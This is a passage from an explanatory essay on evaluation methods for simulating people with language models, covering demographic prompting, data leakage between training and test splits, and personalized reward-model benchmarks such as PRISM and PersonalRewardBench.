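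Combining attributes makes groups shrink quickly. Among 1,000 respondents there may be 150 people over 65, 70 men over 65, and 10 men over 65 who belong to a minority religion. Taday Morocho and colleagues found that descriptions had the largest effects in small groups like the last. Their data include 15 farm workers and 4 farm owners. For the farm owners, the description raised Qwen's exact matches from 33.6 to 39.5 percent, which looks like the largest gain of any occupation in the table. But with four people answering 31 questions each, the gain amounts to about seven of 124 answers.

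Sampling error also creates differences between groups, and researchers who look for the largest gap will find them. Suppose a survey samples 14 people from each of seven groups, and 20 percent of every group would say yes. The highest and lowest groups in the survey would still differ by nearly 30 percentage points on average.

Chen and colleagues report that models exaggerate the gaps between groups, but they calculated the human gaps from the full surveys, with thousands of people, and the models' gaps from about 100 simulated respondents per question. Chance differences therefore add more to the models' gaps. Small samples also inflate the share of variation that a group appears to explain. With 100 respondents in seven political categories, political category would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation even if it had no effect. The typical excess in their American results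 is 3 to 10 points, so noise could account for a good part of it, but not for the jump from 1.5 to 67 percent.

Chen and colleagues' intervals don't solve this, because resampling the same 100 respondents reproduces the chance differences among them. A fairer comparison would calculate the human gap from the real answers of the same 100 people. Both sides would then contain similar sampling error, and any remaining exaggeration would come from the model.

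Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of every group, and suggest statistical models that use information from larger groups when estimating results for small ones. They also want tests to include questions that different groups answer similarly. On these questions, a faithful model should change its answers very little when the group label changes, while a model that relies on stereotypes will show a gap between groups that is absent from the survey.

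## Experiments that hold out people instead of texts

Studies of how people judge texts also use labels such as "rural" or "Catholic". Researchers show several people the same comment, ask each how offensive it is, and train a model to predict every rating from the comment and a few facts about the rater. Because each rater sees many texts and each text has several raters, the researchers can choose whether to test the model on new texts or new people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on both kinds of test. Demographic facts improved predictions for raters in the training data but made almost no difference for new raters.

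### Five rating tasks, divided two ways

The data combine five public collections and contain 147,297 ratings (147,648 according to the published version) from 2,614 US raters. Raters used a five-point scale, except in the safety task, where they chose yes, no or unsure.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
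| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 25,042 | 50 |
| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | 36,050 | about 350 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the exact rating that an individual person gave a text. The model received the text either alone or with the rater's demographics (race, age, gender and education), a number identifying the rater, or both.

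The unseen-item split for intimacy used 1,395 tweets for training and 399 new ones for testing, with the same 261 raters in both. The unseen-person split used ratings from 182 of these people for training and ratings from 53 others for testing.

The score is the macro-average F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for each possible rating, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Random guessing on a five-point scale scores at most 0.20. In the published charts, which show averages over 30 training runs, the scores for all five tasks are between 0.20 and 0.50, so even the best of these models often picks the wrong rating.

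When the texts were new but the raters were known, adding demographics raised the score above the text-only model's on all five tasks. Adding the rater's ID number raised it much more than demographics did, and using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone. When the raters were new, neither demographics nor the ID improved the score more than negligibly on any task. The ID couldn't help because the model had never seen it in training. Demographics could have helped, since the model had trained on many other people of the same age, gender, race or education.

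The ID lets a model learn how a person uses the scale, including habits that have little to do with the text. Careless raters may have contributed to the ID's lead in the safety task, since someone who answers "no" to everything is easy to predict once the model can identify them. The dataset's makers keep 104 raters after filtering out low-quality ones, but the split contained 123.

A smaller run with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern for known raters on intimacy and offensiveness. Even with known raters, demographics helped consistently only when the model was fine-tuned. When Orlikowski and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning it, adding demographics made no difference or slightly worsened results on most tasks, and clearly helped only on politeness, by about 3 points.

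### Attributes as a name tag

If a model learns from demographics how different groups judge texts, demographics should also improve its predictions for people who are not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using them to identify individuals, since a few coarse attributes are enough to single someone out.

Suppose a study has 250 raters. Half are women, an eighth belong to each of eight age brackets, a tenth are Black and a fifth have a graduate degree. If the attributes are independent, the expected number of Black women aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree is

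$$250 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac18 \times \tfrac1{10} \times \tfrac15 \approx 0.3.$$

If the study does include such a woman, the chance that nobody else shares her profile is about 73 percent. If three quarters of the pool are white and half have a college degree, the expected number of white women of the same age with that degree is 5.9, and the chance that such a woman is the only one with her profile is below 1 percent.

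The real pools look similar. The 262 offensiveness raters include 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Under the unseen-item split, the model trains on about 35 ratings from each person. Because this man's four attributes identify him uniquely, the model can learn how he in particular judges comments.

To test this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues took the models trained on all the raters and evaluated them separately on two groups. One group contained everyone whose combination of attributes was unique in the test. The other contained people with the most common combinations, such as the five most frequent ones for offensiveness. Including demographics produced the largest gains for people with unique profiles and no consistent gain for those with common ones.

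The published version also considers the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly, in which case their attributes would carry real information. Orlikowski and colleagues add that nobody can test whether a profile generalizes if only one person has it. They still think it more likely that the model uses a rare profile to identify the person, because the ID produced such large gains. The results for common profiles support this explanation. The model had 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree to learn from, and if people with this profile shared a way of judging comments, the attributes should have improved its predictions for them.

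A more direct check would assign each rater another person's attributes and keep that assignment fixed throughout training and testing. If the gain remained, the model could only be using the attributes to identify individual raters.

Language models may still be able to learn demographic patterns. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variance in ratings in several datasets, including three of theirs. Even a perfect model could gain little from these characteristics, as with the eleven facts about Lithuanian employees. Race affects judgments of offensiveness more clearly when researchers select texts about race, so demographics might explain more of the variance in a test built from such texts.

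### Strangers who rate familiar texts

The unseen-person split separates raters but not texts. Of the 21,632 test texts, 21,550 also appear in the training data with ratings from other people. The average number of training ratings per text ranges from 3 for sentiment to 86 for safety. The model can therefore learn a text's average rating and predict it for every new rater, which is the item-mean baseline applied to texts.

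The overlap in comments between training and test data probably doesn't explain why demographics failed to improve predictions for new people. The text-only model had the same advantage, and a comment's average rating accounts for none of the differences between its raters, so demographics could still have helped. But the overlap does limit what the scores show, because a model that predicts new people's ratings of comments it saw in training may do worse on comments that nobody has rated.

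People and texts can each be known or new, which gives four possible splits. Each supports a different claim.

| | Texts with ratings in the training data | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Known raters | The model can fill in ratings that members of a fixed panel skipped | The model can predict how a person with a history will judge something new |
| New raters | The model can predict how a stranger will judge something that others have judged | The model can predict how a stranger will judge something new |

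Randomly splitting individual ratings produces the easiest test (top left), which holds out neither people nor texts. Orlikowski and colleagues ran the two tests that hold out only one of these (top right and bottom left). Supporting a claim that a model understands how people of a certain background judge texts in general requires holding out both (bottom right).

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, ran this last test on 50,070 comments rated for hate speech by 11,143 people. They also used the same 262 offensiveness raters as Orlikowski and colleagues, but held out only comments there because the pool was too small to hold out people as well. The table gives the change in the area under the curve, in percentage points, when trained models received demographics as well as the text.

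| Model | New raters, new texts (hate speech) | Known raters, new texts (offensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| TID-DeBERTa | +0.18 | +0.81 |
| BERTweet | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | −0.11 | −0.22 |

Four of the five models gained more from demographics when they had trained on the raters they were tested on. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference to the data. The offensiveness dataset is small and was built to include many disputed comments, so the text alone predicts ratings less well and demographics can add more. The models could also have used demographics to identify individual raters, which would produce the same pattern. One result favours this second explanation. When Cai and Zafarani gave demographics to three models that had not trained on any of these raters, performance on the offensiveness data fell by 2.2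 to 8.1 points. Comparing raters who have unique profiles with raters who have common ones would help separate the two explanations.

Their work also contains the best evidence that demographics help predict ratings by people who are absent from the training data. They split the hate-speech data at random 1,400 times, with no rater or comment appearing in both the training and test sets. Demographics helped most when raters largely agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. In one favourable split, the area under the curve rose from 64.7 to 66.0 percent with real demographics and fell to 64.5 when the researchers shuffled the demographics among raters. In an unfavourable split, demographics did not improve the same method. A single random split can therefore make demographics look useful or useless, and a researcher who tried several splits and reported the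 best would be selecting on the test data.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) usefully reports results for known and new raters separately. Its model, DEM-MoE, matched or beat earlier methods for both groups. However, two of the three measures average the predicted ratings for each text before comparing them with the average human rating. A model can do well on those by predicting which texts are offensive overall, even if it can't predict who finds them offensive. The third measure compares the full distribution of ratings, but it still doesn't check whether each predicted rating matches the right person.

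### Whom a demographic prompt helps

A model that has never trained on the raters can't use a profile to identify a particular rater, so prompting it to answer as a member of a group is a cleaner test of what it has learned about that group. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found this method limited as a route to pluralistic alignment, but it compared models with each group's average rating. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) compared the whole spread of ratings and examined each group separately.

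They tested 23 models with openly available weights on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data from Orlikowski and colleagues. After they removed very small groups, 971 raters remained. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from one group, such as women or Black raters. Their similarity score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{W}{4},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and 4 is its largest possible value on a five-point scale. They then subtracted the score without a profile from the score with one. This is the comparison that Wu and Bodhwani propose for group labels, and that the studies of opinion surveys lacked.

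Without a profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones, which are trained further to follow requests, were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to people with a college degree. The models were almost equally close to men and women.

Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero. But profiles moved the instruction-tuned models slightly closer to white raters and men, and further from women, Asian raters and especially Black raters, whose similarity score fell by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30 percent of the predicted ratings one step in the wrong direction.

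To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each change in the models' average rating with the actual difference between the group's ratings and those of all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

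The instruction-tuned models overestimated a real difference for Black raters, predicted a difference for women where none existed, and predicted the difference for Asian raters in the wrong direction. The first two errors fit a stereotype that Black people and women take offence more easily.

An improvement can be just as misleading. Models without a profile gave emails an average politeness of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58. Almost any profile raised the models' ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction that the group actually differed. The similarity score improves when a profile corrects the models' generally low ratings, even though that error has nothing to do with the group. Scoring each profile against a different group's ratings would reveal this. If the prompt "Asian" improved the match with white raters just as much, the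 improvement would not be specific to Asian raters.

The comparison has few human ratings, about six per text before dividing them by group. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their no-profile comparison of groups using equal numbers of raters. White raters stayed ahead of Black raters for the instruction-tuned models and most base models, though the gaps shrank. The profile effect also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt presented the profile as part of an interview, the average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups.

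### How much a deliberate leak adds

The studies of raters compare different ways of splitting the data, which changes the difficulty of the task along with the leak. Medical researchers have tested leakage more directly by building a sound test, introducing one leak at a time and measuring the change. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, using brain scans from four large studies of young people. They used the strength of connections between brain regions to predict age, attention problems and scores on a test of visual puzzles (matrix reasoning).

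The table shows their results for one of the four studies, with 424 to 605 participants. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and real values without leakage, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

| Pipeline | Attention problems | Matrix reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing brain connections on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
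| Duplicating 20 percent of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Placing relatives in both training and test | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Removing the influence of other variables on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The scans contained no usable information about attention problems, yet selecting the model's inputs using all the data, including the test data, produced a correlation of 0.48. The same mistake barely changed the prediction of age, which was already accurate. Two kinds of leakage made little difference, and one lowered the scores. Having relatives in both the training and test sets had little effect, partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. In a sample made up only of twins, putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set raised the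 correlations by 0.02 to 0.04.

The effects varied more in small samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 people from the largest study, splitting families changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With samples of 400, the change was between −0.12 and +0.13. Choosing inputs on all the data also did the least harm in the largest study, which had almost 8,000 participants, because the same connections stand out in any large part of its data.

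These figures don't transfer directly to ratings of texts. When a participant is duplicated, the same scan and the same answer appear in both the training and test sets. When a known rater faces a new text, only their rating habits carry over. The closest equivalent in rating data would be an accidental copy of a person's rating of a text. There is still reason for concern, because leakage inflated results most where the signal without leakage was weakest, and demographics are a weak signal for how an individual rates a text. Rosenblatt and colleagues also expect neural networks to be more vulnerable than the simple regressions they used, because networks can memorize data.

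### When known people are the right test

Many products are designed to use stored information about their users. An email assistant that has stored a hundred of Maria's messages will have to handle new messages from her, so its developers should test it on new texts from known people. If they held out whole people and gave the model no history, they would discard the information the product relies on. For such a product, the large gain from an ID in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues is a real benefit. The gain also appeared on disputed texts, where models with IDs came closest to the real spread of ratings.

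It is a mistake to describe such a result as knowledge about groups. Even if demographics improve predictions for known users, the tests on new people give little support for concluding that a product has learned about older women or Black graduates in general, or that it will serve new customers from these groups well. A product with good user histories may not need demographics, since they added nothing substantial once the model had an ID. As the example of the 250 raters shows, removing the ID while keeping four attributes would not make a user anonymous.

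Most services have both returning and new users, and a single average over all of them hides how well the assistant does for each group. An assistant may predict Maria well after a hundred messages but predict a new customer no better than a model that ignores who is asking. Developers who advertise both abilities need to test on Maria's later messages and, for new customers, on an unseen-person split. The same choice arises in benchmarks built from users' ratings of chatbot answers.

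Rosenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for hospitals. A model needs to be tested on sites absent from its training data only if it is meant for new sites. Even after a careful test, performance can drop noticeably at a new site. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, the best entries in a blind challenge to detect autism from brain scans reached an area under the curve of about 0.80 on the organizers' hidden data and 0.72 at a site added later.

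## Benchmarks built from users' ratings of chatbot answers

A company that wants its chatbot to suit Maria can show her several answers to one question, record which she prefers, and train a reward model to predict her next choice. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to select or improve a chatbot's replies. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user, while a personalized one can score it differently for each. To test whether the personalized model has learned anything about Maria, researchers have to keep some of her choices out of training, and which choices they keep out matters a great deal.

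### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y,u)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ from user $u$, the probability that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1,u)-r(x,y_2,u)]}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the choices people made. An ordinary reward model leaves out $u$.

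Few users rate enough answers to train a whole model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a set of base rewards shared by all users and learns only a few weights for each person. Suppose one base reward measures brevity and another warmth. Answer A scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 4. If Maria's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her rewards are 2.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so she prefers A with 73 percent probability. For a user with the opposite weights, the rewards are 1.4 and 3.4, and the probability falls to 12 percent. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that person's choices.

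Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50 percent. A more demanding baseline is a reward model trained on everyone's choices without user identities. It captures what people like in general, much as the item mean captures the average answer to a survey question.

### How one ranking gives itself away

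PRISM is the most common source of such choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each user wrote a prompt and rated up to four answers from different chatbots on a sliding scale, without seeing the underlying scores from 1 to 100. The user then continued with the chatbot they had rated highest and rated two of its answers at each later turn. The answers came from 21 language models of 2023.

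Because users wrote their own prompts, only Maria rated the four answers she received. Researchers therefore can't subtract an average human rating from hers, as they can with a survey question, and have to use a model to estimate how people in general would rate the answers.

Suppose Maria ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D. Her ranking yields six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. If a researcher splits the pairs at random, A over B and B over C may be in the training set and A over C in the test set. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so if it has learned the two training pairs, it must also rank A above C.

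This happens often. If each pair has a one in five chance of going into the test, the training pairs settle A over C 64 percent of the time, B over D also 64 percent, and A over D 89 percent. They never settle the three pairs of neighbours. Averaged over all six, the share of test pairs that follow by logic alone is

$$\frac{0.64+0.64+0.89}{6}\approx 0.36.$$

A model that memorized its training pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 68 percent without learning anything about Maria or about what makes an answer good. In PRISM, this leak can occur only in opening turns, which supply about two thirds of the pairs, because later turns have only two answers and so only one pair.

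Community Alignment is even more exposed to leakage. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) explain in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that its users saw four answers from a single language model and marked only the best one. Each turn therefore yields three pairs with the same winner, so any one of them in the training data reveals the winner of the other two. When a random fifth of the pairs is held out for testing, 96 percent of the test pairs have at least one other pair from the same turn in the training data.

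Holding out whole turns removes this problem, but answers can still leak through the conversation history. Reward models usually receive the earlier conversation along with the prompt, and in PRISM that text includes the answer the user chose to continue from. If Maria's first turn is in the test set and her second is in the training data, the training data may already contain the winning answer from her first turn.

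| Held out at random | What training and test still share | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | The same answers, and often their order | None about new answers |
| Turns | The same conversations, with earlier winners in the text | None, unless the test turns come last |
| Conversations | The same users | A known user in a new conversation |
| Users | The same chatbots and recruitment methods | A new user |

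In PRISM, holding out users also holds out their prompts. This split is therefore a stricter test than the one used for text raters, in which demographics stopped improving predictions for new people even though the texts had appeared in training.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, separated users from prompts with a four-way split:

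| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training users | Training set | Validation set |
| New users | Calibration set | Test set |

The model learns its base rewards from the training set. It then fits a new user's weights to that user's choices in the calibration set, and the test measures how well those weights predict the same user's choices on new prompts. This supports a claim about new people and new prompts, if each person first supplies some choices. A company might introduce new customers to its chatbot in a similar way, by asking everyone the same few questions.

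The split requires many people to judge the same answers, which PRISM's users did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues so had a language model produce the preferences, which means their split tests predictions of a model's choices rather than people's. About 2 percent of the conversations in Community Alignment begin with a prepared prompt that several users received, so a small version of the split that uses human choices might be possible.

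Other researchers divide PRISM's users into "seen" and "unseen" groups. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) puts half of 1,287 users in each group and gives the model some of the unseen users' choices before testing it on the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also reports the two groups separately and includes an unpersonalized baseline. As in LaMP's split by user, the "unseen" users are left out of only the main training. Users in *One Adapts to Any* averaged only six conversations, so few are left for the test after some are used for the profile.

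### PersonalRewardBench and its filters

Most pairs of chatbot answers can't test personalization because nearly everyone prefers the same answer, as when one is sensible and the other is nonsense. Suppose 80 percent of pairs have an answer that 95 percent of people prefer, and opinion splits evenly on the other 20 percent. A model of general taste would be right 86 percent of the time. Perfect knowledge of every user's taste on the divided pairs would add only 10 percentage points, and a realistic method might add 1 or 2.

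In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built PersonalRewardBench to focus on pairs of answers about which people disagree. They started with data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and kept only users with at least five pairs. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove prompts and answers on which reasonable people would not disagree, such as a request to sort some numbers. Finally, they had five language models judge each pair in both orders, and removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

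| Remaining after each filter | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Users with five or more pairs | 10,092 pairs, 1,004 users | 52,580 pairs, 1,294 users |
| Personalizable prompts and answers | 3,927 pairs, 353 users | 26,663 pairs, 734 users |
| Judges not unanimous | 1,338 pairs, 131 users | 16,705 pairs, 720 users |

These pairs make up 4 percent of the original 33,000 in Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues also dropped PRISM pairs whose two ratings were less than 10 percent apart, so the remaining pairs reflect clear preferences.

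Accuracy on PersonalRewardBench doesn't estimate how often a model would be right about a user's everyday requests, because most of those requests would not pass the benchmark's filters. The last filter also pushes the scores of unpersonalized judges toward 50 percent. Suppose a judge is right on 65 of 100 pairs, and the five filtering models agree on 40 of the 100, 34 of them correctly. If the judge agrees with them on those 40, it is right on only 31 of the remaining 60, or 52 percent. The judge is as good as before, but the filter has removed most of its easy successes. A low score for an unpersonalized judge is therefore partly a result of the selection, and doesn't show that general knowledge is useless for predicting preferences.

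Two of the models that Ryan and colleagues tested as judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, had also been used to filter the benchmark's pairs. Some pairs may have stayed in the benchmark only because one of these two models made a mistake that the other judges did not. Almost any change to that model's prompt could then correct some of the mistakes and look like successful personalization. On PRISM, the full SynthesizeMe method improved these two judges by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and eight judges not used for filtering by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The larger gains for the two filtering models are consistent with this explanation, but Chatbot Arena shows no such pattern. Giving each judge another user's persona would test the explanation directly.

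SynthesizeMe has a language model guess why a user made earlier choices, write a persona from those guesses and add some of the choices as examples. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with what PRISM's users had said they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini rated personas written by Llama 3.3 70B as a strong match for the right user in 56 percent of cases and for a random user in 46 to 47 percent. The personas contain some personal information, but much of their content would fit anyone.

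For the main test, Ryan and colleagues held out half of the users and sorted each user's conversations chronologically. They used the first 70 percent of each test user's record as the profile and the last 30 percent as the test. This split supports claims about later choices by users with a known history, as long as no conversation is divided between the profile and the test. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with 95 percent intervals. GPO, VPL and PAL are earlier personalized reward models that infer a user's preferences from a few choices.

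| Method | Uses the person's profile | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | Yes | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | Yes | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| PAL | Yes | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | No | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

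The fine-tuned reward model without a profile beats GPO, VPL and PAL by 6 to 10 points on PRISM and by 12 to 13 on Chatbot Arena. Adding SynthesizeMe to this model makes no clear difference. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method mainly for prompted judges.

If the pairs left after filtering were purely a matter of individual taste, a model that doesn't know the user could not reach 64 or 68 percent. Many of the pairs must still have an answer that most of these users would prefer, so disagreement among five language models is evidently a poor predictor of disagreement among people.

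### What the unpersonalized baseline saw

The comparison is not quite fair to GPO, VPL and PAL, because the fine-tuned reward model was trained on the unfiltered Chatbot Arena data. That data has 23,025 training pairs, while the filtered version has only 1,338 pairs, including the test pairs. The reward model's lead may come partly from having more data.

It also trained on everything except the test users' target pairs, including those users' earlier choices. Judging by the proportions of the split, these earlier choices make up roughly two fifths of its PRISM training data. The model didn't receive the users' names, but it may have learned preferences that go with the topics they tend to raise. This is fair for a claim about known users, since the personalized methods received the same people's earlier choices, but it would not be fair for a claim about new users.

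Rankings could also have leaked information about the test pairs into the training data. The last filter may remove the pair "A over B" from a test turn but keep "A over C", and training on the removed pair would have helped a model predict the kept one. This leak probably did not occur. If Ryan and colleagues had held back only the 2,500 or so PRISM test pairs that survived the filters, about 50,000 pairs would have been left for training. The actual number was 43,532, close to what remains after removing the last 30 percent of every test user's record.

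*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared personalized and unpersonalized reward models more evenly, using unfiltered PRISM data. All the models were built on the same small language model, trained on the same 1,232 users and tested on 139 others. The unpersonalized model was right 64.5 percent of the time and the seven personalized versions between 49.1 and 62.7 percent, a lead that more training data can't explain.

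The main text of Rezk and colleagues' paper gives higher figures, 77.9 percent for the unpersonalized model and 52.8 to 74.3 percent for the others, but these come from only one test pair per user. Sampling error with 139 pairs is only about 4 points, so the selected pairs were probably also easier than the rest. Rezk and colleagues also had to alter some of the methods. They rebuilt Shenfeld and colleagues' method to score single answers, and trained LoRe without the ready-made reward model used in the original work. They add that LoRe's published code does not reproduce its results on PRISM because of faults in the original data preparation. Their comparison therefore shows that these methods fail easily on real choices, but it does not show that every method must fail.

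*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses PersonalRewardBench, reports a clearer gain. It trains a model to write a persona and weighted criteria for each request before scoring the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model reached 65.3 percent on PRISM and 72.7 percent on Chatbot Arena, compared with 63.3 and 67.2 percent for the unpersonalized reward model in the paper's rerun. The standard errors are about 0.6 points on PRISM and 2 on Chatbot Arena, so these leads are modest but probably not due to chance. Scoring each answer many times and adding the views of similar users raised the results to 68.1 and 75.9 percent, but this was the best of nine settings that the paper compared on the same test data.

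The gain could come from better reasoning about answers in general, since the baseline writes no criteria. In one of the nine settings, Zhang and colleagues scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, and accuracy fell to 57.7 percent on PRISM and 66.9 percent on Chatbot Arena. This setting is close to a matched-record control, and the drop suggests that the user's own history matters. However, the similar users had been discussing other topics, so part of the drop may have come from criteria that didn't suit the request.

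Chatbot Arena's data are also public. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1 percent on the Chatbot Arena part of the benchmark but only 56.5 percent on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues think it plausible that Google tuned the model on the Chatbot Arena data. If so, the higher score partly reflects train-test overlap, which later researchers can't remove by splitting the data differently.

### Learning the chatbot instead of the user

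An unpersonalized reward model can do well by learning what people generally value in an answer, but it can also learn accidents of the dataset. To find out which, Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization, the difference between how well a model predicts a pair it has trained on and how well it predicts the same pair when it has not:

$$\text{memorization}=E\big[P(\text{correct})\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-E\big[P(\text{correct})\mid\text{pair held out}\big].$$

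If a model gives Maria's choice a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, the difference is 0.40.

Measuring this requires training the same model many times. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with each user left out of five subsets. They always removed a user's entire record, so that none of that user's choices could help predict the others. They also chose the subsets so that any two users were both missing from at most three. Otherwise, the effect of removing one user could easily be mistaken for the effect of removing another.

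They then looked for features of the answers and users that correlated with how accurate the predictions were. In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 chatbots had written each answer. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, but it could recognize their styles. It strongly favoured some chatbots, and did much worse on new pairs in which the user had preferred an answer from a less popular one. When both answers came from the same chatbot, its accuracy fell even on training pairs.

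Knowing which of these chatbots people preferred has some value, since they often had good reasons. But holding out users doesn't stop a reward model from using this knowledge, because the same 21 chatbots appear in both the training and test data. A high score may then show that the model can tell a good chatbot of 2023 from a poor one, which is weak evidence that it has learned a user's values or can judge today's chatbots. Holding out some of the chatbots would test this. An easier check is to report accuracy separately for PRISM's opening turns, where the compared answers come from different chatbots, and for its later turns, where they come from the same one.

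Community Alignment has only one chatbot, but the reward models' predictions there still became much worse for users with at most a secondary education when these users were held out of training. These users did not differ from the others in their command of English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's makers had added to reach people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized traces of how the dataset was assembled. The people in the second round may also have had different preferences, which a model could not have learned without their data.

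The reward models also used length as a shortcut. On new pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more complex answer, and they had to memorize the cases in which a user preferred the shorter one. This matters because a personalized model should serve users who like brief answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are associations. Each user was also held out only five times. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out data peaked after one, so ordinary reward models probably memorize less. A partial repeat with a model three times as large gave similar results.

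### From choosing answers to writing them

Even an honest accuracy score only measures the choice between two existing answers. A user wants the chatbot to write a good one. Rezk and colleagues tested whether the first ability predicts the second, using a method called reward-guided decoding. The chatbot writes one token at a time, and each possible next token $v$ gets the score

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})+\lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

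where $\pi$ is the chatbot's own probability, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $r_u$ is the user's reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. This steers a chatbot toward a user without retraining it.

They first measured how often this combined score still ranks the answer a user preferred above the one the user rejected, and called this policy accuracy. They then used Kendall's tau to compare how reward accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, tau was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the chatbot. On PRISM it was 0.17 to 0.29. At a tau of 0.08, the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in 54 percent of pairs of methods, and at 0.31 in about 66 percent.

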